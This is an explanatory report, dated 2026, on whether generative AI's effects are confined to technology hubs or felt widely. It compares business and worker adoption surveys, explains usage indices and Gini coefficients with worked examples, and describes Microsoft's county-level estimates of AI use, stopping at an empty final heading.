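# Are the Effects of AI Concentrated in Technology Hubs or Felt Across the Population?

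## What does it mean to say that AI's effects are concentrated or widespread?

A few companies, most of them in or near San Francisco, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people far from there use them. This report is mainly about generative AI, which includes programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that write text or computer code on request. It also includes agents, which use the same models to carry out longer jobs with little supervision. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later informed people still disagree about whether the technology has changed life for the general population or mainly for those who make it and work closely with it.

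Some say AI has already brought major change. On 11 February 2026 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI start-up OthersideAI, wrote that he was "no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job". He would describe an application in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) warned people in law, medicine, accounting and customer service that they were next, and said those who build the systems estimated it would take one to five years. In April Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote that people were "witnessing the largest change to society in a long time, and perhaps ever", according to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026). Bernie Sanders, a US senator who wants to ban superintelligent AI, disagrees with Altman on most points but agrees on the scale of the change. In early December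 he told the Senate that AI was "being deployed in virtually every area of our society", as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

Others see much the same world as before. Nathan Lambert, who works in the AI industry and writes the newsletter Interconnects, took a few weeks off for his wedding and reported in September 2026 that he could easily have gone the whole time without thinking about AI. He had used it for web searches and a seating chart. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". Three weeks later the economist Paul Krugman complained in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026) of a technology with "hardly any of the benefits trickling down to regular Americans". The essay's subtitle is "Trillions of dollars in spending, higher interest rates, hardly any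 jobs". In Platformer's *The man who tried 200 to-do apps has some advice about AI*, David Pierce, a technology journalist at The Verge, said of how people organise their work that everyone has decided everything is about to change, "but actually, none of it has changed yet".

The two camps concede more to each other than their headlines suggest. Shumer admits that for most readers the future "just hasn't knocked on your door yet". Lambert thinks that for knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the US economy, AI either is as fundamental as electricity or soon will be. Krugman wrote in June that the spread of AI "may be the most rapid adoption of a major new technology in history", but added in *Technology and Social Change* (Krugman, 2026) that its economic impact remained unclear. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a fair amount of it comes from people using "effects"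 and "everywhere" to mean different things.

### Building AI, using it, and feeling its effects

A technology hub is a metropolitan area with an outsized share of the firms, investment and specialists that build a technology. For AI, that is chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area. Lichtenberg (2026), in *America's new AI map shows something surprising*, lists the places investors associate with AI (San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boston) and gives the usual reasons, which are venture capital, university laboratories and a supply of engineers. Shumer narrows this to a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies. Nobody in the dispute seriously denies that the building of AI is concentrated. The data centres that run the models are in many other places, but they have few staff, and hosting one does not make a county a hub.

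People can use a chatbot anywhere they have a phone and a connection, and living near the people who make it gives them no special access. Much of the talk about "technology circles" is about how much people use AI rather than where they live. When Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called AI adoption "a tale of two cities", he was contrasting heavy users with everyone else. A programmer in Ohio who runs agents all day is a heavy user, while a San Francisco bus driver who has never opened ChatGPT is not. A claim that AI matters only "in a bubble" could therefore be about certain places or certain people, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

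AI can also affect people who never use it. At the Richmond Neighborhood Center in San Francisco, more than 200 people are waiting for a place at the food pantry. The centre is a couple of miles from a cluster of AI companies, and *AI is powering an economy in which many Americans are falling behind* (CNN, 2026) described how those companies' salaries push up rents and house prices. Tenants there are affected by AI through their rent, whether or not they use it. Living in a hub doesn't necessarily mean benefiting from AI, either. Axios's San Francisco newsletter (2026) reported that AI firms in the city were hiring heavily while the wider technology sector shed jobs. Far from any hub, residents who voted in November 2026 to restrict data centres were also responding to AI, and some of them may never have used it.

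Krugman's argument depends almost entirely on indirect effects of this kind. He holds that AI spending has played a major role in raising interest rates. If he is right, a family in rural Maine that wants a mortgage pays something for the AI boom, and the costs of AI are about as widespread as an economic effect can be. He thinks the gains are concentrated. The economics writer Noah Smith replied five days later in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026). He also focused on people who need not use AI, in his case the construction workers who build data centres, so neither argument depends on how many Americans use a chatbot. Krugman looked at spending on nonresidential construction, while Smith argued that anyone who cares about jobs should count the workers.

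### Adoption, intensity and outcomes

Among those who do use AI there is a second distinction to draw, and it causes at least as much confusion.

Adoption means whether a person or firm uses AI at all within a stated period, so adoption figures depend on the period chosen. They also depend on how much use counts. In *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo objects that journalists treat having tried AI as though it were using it constantly, and he sets out how far the thresholds differ. DuckDuckGo makes its AI features optional, so it has an interest in people who are wary of them. Microsoft uses telemetry (usage data that software records automatically) to estimate an AI User Share, the share of working-age people in a place who actively use AI tools, and it counts someone only after 90 minutes of use in a month. Datos, another firm,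 counted desktop computers that visited AI sites ten or more times a month. A retired teacher who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a month is an adopter in a survey that asks whether she has used AI this year, but neither Microsoft nor Datos would count her. This is one reason published adoption figures disagree as widely as they do.

Intensity of use covers how often adopters use AI, for how much of their work, and how much they hand over to it. Lambert with his seating chart and Shumer with his four-hour absences are both adopters, as is Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, who said on a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to swarms of agents. A headcount treats all three the same. Delegation matters as much as hours, because someone who asks for a draft and rewrites it is still doing the job, while describing the result and walking away changes what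 the job is.

An outcome is a measurable change that results from AI use, such as a change in pay, employment, output, prices, exam results or health. Heavy use doesn't guarantee one. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gave the example of lenders who use AI to review the documents in a loan application, which makes that step faster and cheaper but leaves the rest of the process unchanged. She compared this to replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor without changing the factory floor.

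Each step can fail to lead to the next. A firm may buy licences that its staff hardly use. Staff may use the tool all day without any effect that shows up in the firm's accounts. An outcome can also occur without prior adoption, as the San Francisco tenant's case shows. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, told Lichtenberg in May 2026 that "a lot of normal people are adopting AI". That claim is about adoption, while Pierce's "none of it has changed yet" is about outcomes, so both can be true at once.

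### Why the gap could be large and temporary

A general-purpose technology is one that most industries can use but whose full benefit depends on further inventions and reorganisation, so there is a long gap between the first uses and the results. Electricity is the standard example. In the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026), Daly counted nearly a hundred years from Michael Faraday's work on electric current in 1830 to the point where electricity lifted productivity growth across the economy. In between, people had to invent the light bulb and the electric motor, build a grid, redesign factories around the new power source and retrain workers. Spending of this kind, on training, data, equipment and new ways of working, is called complementary investment, and the need for it is one of several things that can hold a technology back.

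Diffusion is the spread of a technology across people, firms and places over time, and the adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and coming into common use. Shumer and Lambert roughly agree that in early 2026 the changes from AI are large for people who work with it closely and small for most others, but they disagree about how long the adoption lag will be. Shumer expects the rest of the office economy to follow within a few years, while Lambert places 2026 in the first half-decade of a 50-year process. Data on who is using which AI tools this month can't settle the disagreement, because it would look the same at the start of a fast spread as at the start of a slow one.

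Slow effects can still be large. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor coined the phrase "AI as normal technology" for their own view, and the first point listed in their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

### Two measures of concentration

Two measures of geographic concentration come up repeatedly. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calculates the Anthropic AI Usage Index by dividing a place's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A value of 1 means that the place uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly apply to incomes, measures how unevenly use is spread across a whole set of places. It is 0 when every place uses AI equally per person, and it approaches 1 when a single place out of many accounts for all the use.

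Suppose a country has just two regions, with the same number of working-age people in each.

| | Share of working-age population | Share of AI use | Usage index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Region B | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |

Region A's index is 25 divided by 50, or 0.5, and Region B's is 75 divided by 50, or 1.5. The Gini coefficient is calculated from a graph that adds regions in order from the lowest use per person to the highest, with the running share of population along the bottom and the running share of use up the side. The line goes from zero to the point where half the people account for a quarter of the use, then up to 100% of both. If use per person were equal, the line would be a straight diagonal. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under the actual line is 0.375. The Gini coefficient is the difference, 0.125, divided by 0.5, which is 0.25.

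The indices and the Gini coefficient measure shares of use, so they would not change if use in both regions grew tenfold. A Gini coefficient of 0.25 could describe a country where hardly anyone uses AI or one where nearly everyone does. The index also combines how many people use AI with how much each of them uses it, so Region B's 1.5 could come from many ordinary users or from a few thousand programmers who use it constantly. And because the index covers only one company's product, it would understate AI use in a region whose employers all bought a competitor's.

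Measured concentration also depends on the size of the areas being compared. Suppose each region is split into a city and a countryside of equal population, with all of Region A's use in its city and Region B's use divided evenly between its two halves. The Gini coefficient over the four areas is then about 0.31, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Comparing a figure for states with a figure for counties therefore can't show a trend.

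### What each side would have to show

Someone who holds that AI's effects are confined to the hubs has to show that people elsewhere rarely use AI, or use it too lightly to change anything that matters. They also have to show that the effects that reach people who don't use AI, through rents, interest rates, construction work and electricity bills, are small outside the hubs. The location of the laboratories, which everyone agrees on, isn't enough to show this, and neither are personal impressions. Lambert may be right that AI barely touched his weeks in New England, but a worker there whose application a firm rejected because it had automated the job would not have noticed AI either.

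The case for effects across the population has a different weakness, which is that its supporters may be tempted to treat adoption as proof. AI could be "deployed in virtually every area," as Sanders says, without changing most people's lives. Supporters need to show outcomes in places and occupations far from AI development, and give some reason to think AI caused them. That requires comparing workers, firms or counties that are alike except in how much they use AI or how exposed their work is to it. Smith's construction jobs show why. He counts the rise since late 2022, but by his own account deportations were reducing the number of builders during that period, so the change in the total combines AI's contribution with the effects of several other factors.

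Shumer's and Lambert's forecasts need different evidence, which would show whether the places and people who started late are catching up, and how fast. Krugman's position also needs its own test. He says that the gains go to a few people while the costs reach almost everyone, so even perfectly equal chatbot use (a Gini coefficient of zero) would not count against him.

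## How many people and firms use AI, and why do the figures disagree?

Some estimates put the share of American businesses that use AI at about a quarter, and others at more than half. For individuals, published estimates range from a third to nearly two thirds. Most of these estimates come from careful work, but they measure different things.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.2% to 24.6% in the ten months to early October 2026 (Wink, *The cities using AI the most aren't the ones building it*, 2026). Gallup surveys employees, and half of them said in February 2026 that they use AI in their work (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). Four economists run a quarterly survey of adults aged 18 to 64. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62%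 of these adults used generative AI in May 2026, and that 45% of workers used it for their jobs.

In a Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50) survey of nearly 21,000 adults for an August 2025 report, half had used at least one major AI tool, according to the Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025). Microsoft's AI User Share is based on telemetry, so it doesn't depend on people remembering or admitting that they use AI. It was about 31% for the US in early 2026 and 33.0% in the second quarter. Ramp, a company that handles spending for other businesses, measures the share of its customers that pay for AI, which was 55.9% in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists this figure alongside the others.

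| Source | Who counts | When | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, via Wink | Businesses with employees | Sept–Oct 2026 | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Microsoft | Working-age residents | Second quarter 2026 | At least 90 minutes in a month | 33.0% |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers aged 18–64 | May 2026 | Generative AI for the job | 45% |
| Gallup, via Tech Newsday | Employees | Feb 2026 | AI at work, even a few times a year | 50% |
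| CHIP50, via Shorenstein Center | All adults | Aug 2025 report | Any major AI tool | 50% |
| Ramp, via Benaich | Ramp's business customers | Sept 2026 | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Bick and colleagues | Adults aged 18–64 | May 2026 | Generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 62% |

Dates account for some of the spread, since use was growing throughout, but the design of the surveys accounts for more.

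### How the Census Bureau counts firms

The Census figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and splits them into six panels of roughly 200,000. Every two weeks it invites one panel to answer online, so each business's turn comes once every 12 weeks. The survey covers only employers, which leaves out self-employed people with no staff. It also excludes farm production, public administration and religious organisations, among others, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

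The survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't respond. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses replied when the bureau added extra questions about AI from November 2025 to February 2026, a response rate of around 10%. The bureau weights the replies to make up for low response in particular states, sectors and size groups, but it can't adjust for other differences between businesses of the same size in the same state and sector. If dentists who use AI are more likely to respond than similar dentists who don't, the published share of businesses using AI will be too high, and the margin of error won't account for this.

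When the series began in September 2023, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the last two weeks. Only 3.7% said yes, and the figure had reached about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The survey's designers chose the narrow wording to capture significant use, Allen (2026) explains in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Respondents may still have struggled with the question. Ramp (2026), which promotes a rival index, objected that a software company doesn't make "goods" the way a factory does, and that the question left out finance, sales and customer service. European data support the complaint about missing functions. Among EU firms that use AI, 21% use it in production and 35% in marketing and sales, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*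 (2026).

On 17 November 2025 the bureau began asking instead whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions", and the measured share rose from about 10% to 17%. A government shutdown had stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, so firms did not answer both versions in any fortnight. But the old series took two years to rise six points, so very little of a seven-point jump in a few weeks can be new use.

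The new wording also changed which firms appear to use AI. Allen's figures imply that the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose from about 5% to 12%, while the share of professional services firms, such as law, accounting and engineering firms, rose from about 23% to 33%. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. Presumably many manufacturers had been using AI in the office and not on the production line. The old series therefore made AI use look more concentrated in knowledge businesses than it was.

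The series used the same wording for ten months from November 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by a data consultancy, lists every reading, including 17.2% for the fortnight ending 30 November, 19.8% in April, 21.7% at the end of June and 24.6% on 4 October. Single readings vary because each comes from a different panel. The share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026, and was back to 18.9% a month later. The bureau replaced its entire sample in July, which could have produced a false jump, but the readings on either side were 21.5%, 21.8% and 22.4%, so the rise over the ten months looks real.

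Short dips in this series have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed use among firms with 250 or more employees falling from around 14% to 12%. The programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), which put the same group at about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October, both under the broader question.

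He also found that the question had changed again. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) records that President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 telling the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Since 19 October the bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it was formerly called AI. The share reporting use fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, changes no larger than the usual variation. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the proportion answering "do not know" rose to 13.9%, but notes that nobody has established a link with the new name. That proportion was 10% or 11% late in 2025.

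At the same time, the bureau replaced its examples, "machine learning" and "natural language processing", with phrases such as "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding". The concrete examples could raise the share by reminding managers of uses they would otherwise have forgotten, while the odd name could lower it. It is safest to treat the readings since mid-October as a separate, third series.

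The "do not know" answers also affect the reported level of AI use, because the bureau includes them in the total when it calculates percentages. At the end of 2025, about 18% of businesses said yes. Without the "do not know" answers, the share is about 20%.

### Why 17% of firms can employ 67% of workers

Even perfect surveys of firms and workers would give different figures for AI use, because most firms are small but most people work for larger ones. Suppose a town has 90 firms with 5 staff each and 10 firms with 200 each, and that nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI. Then 17% of the firms use AI, but those firms employ about 67% of the workers.

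| | Firms | Staff | Firms using AI | Staff at those firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 staff) | 90 | 450 | 9 | 45 |
| Large (200 staff) | 10 | 2,000 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Total | 100 | 2,450 | 17 | 1,645 |

Seventeen of the town's 100 firms (17%) use AI. Those firms employ 1,645 of its 2,450 workers (67%). If a third of those employees use AI themselves, about 548 people use it, or 22% of all the town's workers. A journalist could accurately report any of the three percentages as the town's rate of AI use.

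In the American economy, as in the invented town, a small share of firms employs most workers. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and employ 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms are also more likely to use AI, though by a smaller margin than in the town. In Willison's October averages, 33.5% of firms with 100 to 249 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in every size group below 50. Firms with one to four employees were slightly ahead of those with five to 19. Small firms caught up a little over the summer. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) had found no significant growth in AI use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

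Weighting firms by their number of employees gives a higher rate of AI use. In the supplement to the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's estimate was much higher. In November 2025 it put questions about AI to about a thousand executives in its Survey of Business Uncertainty, and it estimated that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI. Allen attributes a considerable part of the gap between this figure and the 18% to the mix of firms in each sample and how the researchers weight them. That is probably not the main reason, because the 32% figure is also weighted by employment and is still 46 points lower than Atlanta's.

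Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the question is worded. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and counted a firm if it used any of them. Counting only firms that used large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) lowers the figure from 78% to 54%. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, also uses a list, with eight technologies. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. From that ratio, St. Louis Fed economists estimated that a European-style question would have put the US figure at 34% in early 2025. When the Census Bureau broadened its question that November, it got 17%. Firms seem to report more AI use when they see a list of particular tools than when they have to decide what "AI" covers.

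Unlike in the invented town, surveys can show a larger share of workers using AI than working for employers that use it. In November 2025, 41% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs, but the Census Bureau found that only 32% worked at firms that used any AI. Some of the gap may be government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out. Some of it depends on whether the person filling in the form counts workers' use of AI as use by "this business". In the same Census supplement, 23% of firms reported that their workers used AI for work tasks, five points more than reported that the business did. Weighted by employment, that 23% share is 41%.

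The two surveys' figures match, but they would be consistent only if everyone at those firms used AI. So managers probably still miss some of their staff's use, or some workers count uses that their managers would not. Allen doubts that unapproved "shadow" use is still a major cause of the disagreement, because executives in the Atlanta survey report such high rates. But those executives were answering a much wider question, and may know little about which of their staff use chatbots.

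### What people report about themselves

Gallup's 50% includes employees who use AI at work only "a few times a year", the lowest answer that counts as use, according to Semafor's *More Americans using AI at work, poll finds* (2025). The pollster asked 23,717 employees how often they used AI in their role and counted anyone who had used it over the course of a year, as Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) points out. A two-week window like the Census Bureau's would miss most people who use AI that rarely. Gallup's trend is more useful than its level because the frequency scale stayed the same. Use at work rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 40% in the second quarter of 2025, 45% in the third and 50% in early 2026.

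Bick and colleagues ask about AI use without specifying a time period. They define generative AI, name ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They also ask a matching question about life outside work, to which 55% said yes in May 2026. Each quarter they pay about 5,000 people from a commercial online panel to answer, choosing them to match the population by age, sex, education, income and other traits.

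People who join online panels may well be keener on new software than their neighbours, and quotas can't fully correct for that. But the survey's figures for employment, hours, earnings and working from home are close to the government's. Its estimate of ChatGPT use also agreed with a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, which sampled home addresses at random and included people with no internet access. The economists regard their rate as a lower bound, since people may not count features such as email autocomplete as using AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary of the survey gives the overall rate in August 2024 as 45%, so it rose by 17 points in 21 months.

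CHIP50's 50% is lower than the economists' 62% partly because CHIP50 surveyed adults of all ages, including retired people, and partly because the surveys were nine months apart. ChatGPT alone accounted for 37%.

Microsoft's 33.0% and the 62% cover nearly the same age range in the same quarter. If both are right, close to half of the people who say they use generative AI use it for less than 90 minutes a month, or about 20 minutes a week. This inference is rough because Microsoft has to estimate much of what it can't observe, but it is consistent with survey data on how often people use AI.

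### How much they use it

In Gallup's February poll, 50% of employees used AI, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily. Among the workers that Bick and colleagues surveyed in November 2025, 35% had used generative AI at least once in the previous week and 12% had used it every day. The *AI Adoption Report* (2025) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found much higher daily use at work, rising from 15% in April 2025 to 22% in August. Gallup's figure for mid-2025 was 8%. That gap is too large to be explained by a change in use over the summer, so the pollsters must have been counting different things, and a trend drawn from NORC's 22% to Gallup's 13% would be misleading.

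Average weekly hours spent using generative AI for work have been flat among its users since November 2024, and hours outside work have risen only slightly. Individual users may still be increasing their use, because the average covers a growing group. If people who started in 2026 use AI for half an hour a week, they pull the average down, so it can stay level while those who began in 2024 use it more each month.

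Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Bick and colleagues sum up the pattern as "widespread but shallow". More than a fifth of workers use generative AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but only one occupation in six passes 70%. The rate is 81% among computer programmers and 80% among chief executives, compared with 14% among janitors and 8% among receptionists, so it isn't high in every office job. The economists also measured use by task. The highest rate was for reading documents to gather technical information, where 61% of the people who do the task use AI for it.

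Firms' use of AI is also shallow. Of the firms that use it, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers use AI for particular tasks, 85% report writing or editing and about half report searching for information, according to Bonney and colleagues.

Ramp's index tracks firms' spending, which is a stronger sign of commitment than a survey answer. It rose from 46.6% in January 2026 to 55.9% in September. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but all are Ramp customers, and firms that run their spending through a fairly new technology company aren't typical. Benaich, an investor in AI companies, adds that the index misses free tools and purchases made elsewhere. He gives a similar warning about the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisations. The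 survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

There is little national evidence on AI agents. The main surveys ask yes-or-no questions, with some follow-ups on frequency, so their headline figures don't separate agents from chatbots. The Census supplement comes closest to measuring delegation. Two thirds of firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks. Among firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number. In August 2025, Gallup's respondents named chatbots and virtual assistants as their main AI tools by a wide margin. All of these data are from February 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved a good deal since.

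### Firm size and age across rich countries

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, reported on AI in its *Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026*. In 2025, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI, compared with 52% of those with 250 or more, according to *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026). The OECD expects the gap to persist without targeted support, and projects that by 2030 uptake among large firms could still be nearly 80% higher than the average. The relative gap would then be narrower than in 2025, when the large firms' rate was 160% higher. Smaller firms face limited finance and skills, uncertainty about data law, and the cost of fitting AI into their existing systems.

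The OECD's 52% for large firms isn't comparable with the Census Bureau's 40.7%, because many OECD countries use Eurostat's list of technologies. The gap therefore doesn't show that the US is behind. When researchers put similar questions to workers in the US and Europe, a larger share of Americans report using AI.

AI use varies more by age among people than by size among firms. Across the OECD, 37% of individuals used generative AI in 2025, but the rate was 68% among those aged 16 to 24 and 14% among those aged 55 to 74. Older people's internet use rose from 58% to 87% in the decade to 2025, so most of them are online. When asked about AI, 43% of older adults saw no need for it, while 12% cited a lack of skills and 9% a lack of awareness. Training would do little for people who don't want to use AI. The age gap also affects the American figures, because a survey that stops at age 64 leaves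 out many of the people least likely to use AI.

### What adoption can and cannot show

People who build AI are a tiny fraction of those who use it. Even by Microsoft's strict count, a third of working-age Americans use AI, far more than work in the technology industry. An argument that AI matters only to insiders has to rest on depth of use or on results, because use itself is widespread.

Firms also seem to predict their own AI use fairly well, at least up to six months ahead. According to Allen, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau in early 2025 that they expected to be using AI by midyear, and the share using it at midyear was close to that. Around the turn of 2026, firms' answers implied that use would reach 22% within six months, and the late-July figure was 21.8%.

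A yes-or-no question about AI use can't detect changes among people who already use it. In Bick and colleagues' survey, 79% of software developers use generative AI for work. A developer who accepted a few lines of suggested code in 2024 and directs a group of agents in 2026 would answer yes both times, though little of her working day may be the same. The adoption rate can therefore stay level while heavy users' jobs change completely. It can also overstate change among light users, since a rise from 40% to 50% can consist entirely of people who have tried a chatbot on a few emails.

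Firms also report few effects so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the Census supplement, only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. Firms were more likely to have cut jobs if they used AI in more functions and spent more on changing how they operate. After Bonney and colleagues accounted for these two factors, firms whose staff used AI for more of their tasks were no more likely to have cut jobs.

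## Where do the users live and work?

The national adoption rate doesn't show whether AI users live all over the country or in a dozen cities. That requires local figures, which three organisations publish. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in every US county. The Census Bureau reports the share of businesses that use it in each state and in the 25 largest metropolitan areas. Anthropic calculates how much people in each state use Claude. Washington DC is at or near the top of all three lists. New York is above average on two and well below average on the third, mostly because the organisations count different things.

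### How Microsoft estimates AI use in a county

Microsoft published its county estimates in late May 2026, and Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*. They use telemetry from Microsoft products, most of it from desktop and laptop computers. To filter out bots and passing traffic, they keep only "stable" users, people with at least 90 minutes of use in a month. They calculate what share of these people use a major AI service, such as Microsoft's own Copilot or its rivals ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They assign each user to a county by IP address, which shows roughly where an internet connection is.

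The 90-minute threshold is probably less demanding than it sounds, because the researchers seem to be describing time on the computer rather than time using AI. If so, the gap between Microsoft's 33% and the 62% of adults who tell Bick and colleagues that they use generative AI is little help in estimating how many people use it only lightly.

Telemetry alone gives poor estimates for small places. Harding County, New Mexico, has 635 residents, so a single family taking up ChatGPT could noticeably change its raw figure. The researchers therefore use a Bayesian model, which starts with an expected rate for each county and moves it toward the observed rate, by more where there is more data. The expected rate depends on the rates in adjoining counties, the state's overall rate, the county's age mix, and whether the county is metropolitan, small-town or rural. The model calculates the log-odds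 of AI use (the logarithm of users divided by non-users) as a national baseline plus a term for each of these influences and one for the county itself.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the expected rate for a county is 15%, but 10 of the 40 people Microsoft can observe there use AI, which is 25%. If the expected rate carries as much weight as 200 observed people, the estimate is (40 × 25% + 200 × 15%) ÷ 240, or 16.7%. With 20,000 observed people and the same two rates, the estimate is 24.9%. Microsoft's own data largely determine the estimate for Maricopa County, Arizona, which contains Phoenix, but contribute almost nothing to the estimate for Harding County.

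After running the model, the researchers make three corrections. First, they replace the estimates for 268 of the 3,143 counties, mostly small ones, with simpler estimates based on age and state, because the location data there look unreliable or the telemetry covers implausibly many people for the resident population. Next, they adjust every county's estimate for how many residents have computers, smartphones and broadband, because the telemetry misses most AI use on phones and everyone who is offline. Finally, they multiply all the estimates by a single factor so that the average across the working-age population matches Microsoft's national AI User Share, which was about 31% in early 2026.

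Because of this last step, the county figures can show how places differ, but they add nothing to Microsoft's existing national estimate. If that estimate is a tenth too high, every county's is too. The broadband correction is reasonable, since people without a connection can't use a chatbot, but it presumably means that part of the measured rural gap comes from data on internet access and not from observed use of AI.

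### Cities, small towns and campuses

AI User Share is 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in counties with small towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Misra and colleagues use the Department of Agriculture's classes, which count a county as rural if it has no town of 5,000 people. Even in rural counties, about one working-age person in six uses AI, but that is about half the metropolitan rate. The gap is slightly wider in relative terms in Minnesota, where Axios (2026) reported that 28.4% of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 13.1% in rural ones.

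Rural America is older and poorer than the cities, but Juan Lavista Ferres, who led the Microsoft work, told Lichtenberg that a big gap in AI use remains after his team controls for age, income and demographic make-up. Rural residents also trust AI less, which may contribute to the gap.

College towns have the country's highest rates of AI use. Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William and Mary, leads with 73.2%, followed by Harrisonburg, Virginia, at 67.5% and Madison County, Idaho, at 67.2%, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). All the top 15 counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents have a college or university. Arkansas ranks 40th among the states, but Washington County in the north-west, home of the University of Arkansas, has a rate of 45.2%, as Axios' *Higher-ed counties lead Arkansas in AI usage* (2026)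 reported.

AI adoption averages 28.6% in counties where more than a tenth of residents are aged 18 to 24, against 20.3% in the others, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. Both figures are below the national 31% because the averages give a county of 2,000 people the same weight as Los Angeles. Lavista Ferres noted that college towns' numbers usually fall when students leave for the summer, so a high rate in Williamsburg is weak evidence that AI has changed much for the town's permanent residents.

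Maryland, Utah, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey lead the states in AI use, and West Virginia, Maine, Montana, Mississippi and Vermont trail. Lavista Ferres said he was surprised that California isn't in the top five, given that most of the models come from there. The early figures he gave Lichtenberg, which differ from the final release by a few tenths of a point, put Texas at 35.4%, California at 34.1% and New York at 32.9%. The gaps between those three states are too small to support much of a conclusion, but West Virginia, at 20.8%, is clearly behind California.

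Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) reports that adoption among the 35 largest metropolitan areas ranges from just over 25% in Pittsburgh to almost 40% in Washington DC, which is ahead of San Francisco, Seattle and Boston. Misra and colleagues suggest that Washington leads because of its federal, legal and consulting work, and also point to high use in Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta. Many of the lower-ranked metros are older industrial regions. But even Pittsburgh's rate is higher than the average for small-town counties, so whether people live in a large metro seems to matter more than which one they live in.

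Among counties with similar urban class, age mix and household income, those with more jobs in professional and technical services, information, health care and finance have higher AI use, and those with more jobs in manufacturing, farming, construction or mining have lower use. The model did not use industry as an input, so this result was not built into the estimates.

The countries that build AI also aren't always the ones where the largest share of people use it. The US builds most of the leading models, but Microsoft ranks it 21st in the world by that share.

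### How far to trust a county figure

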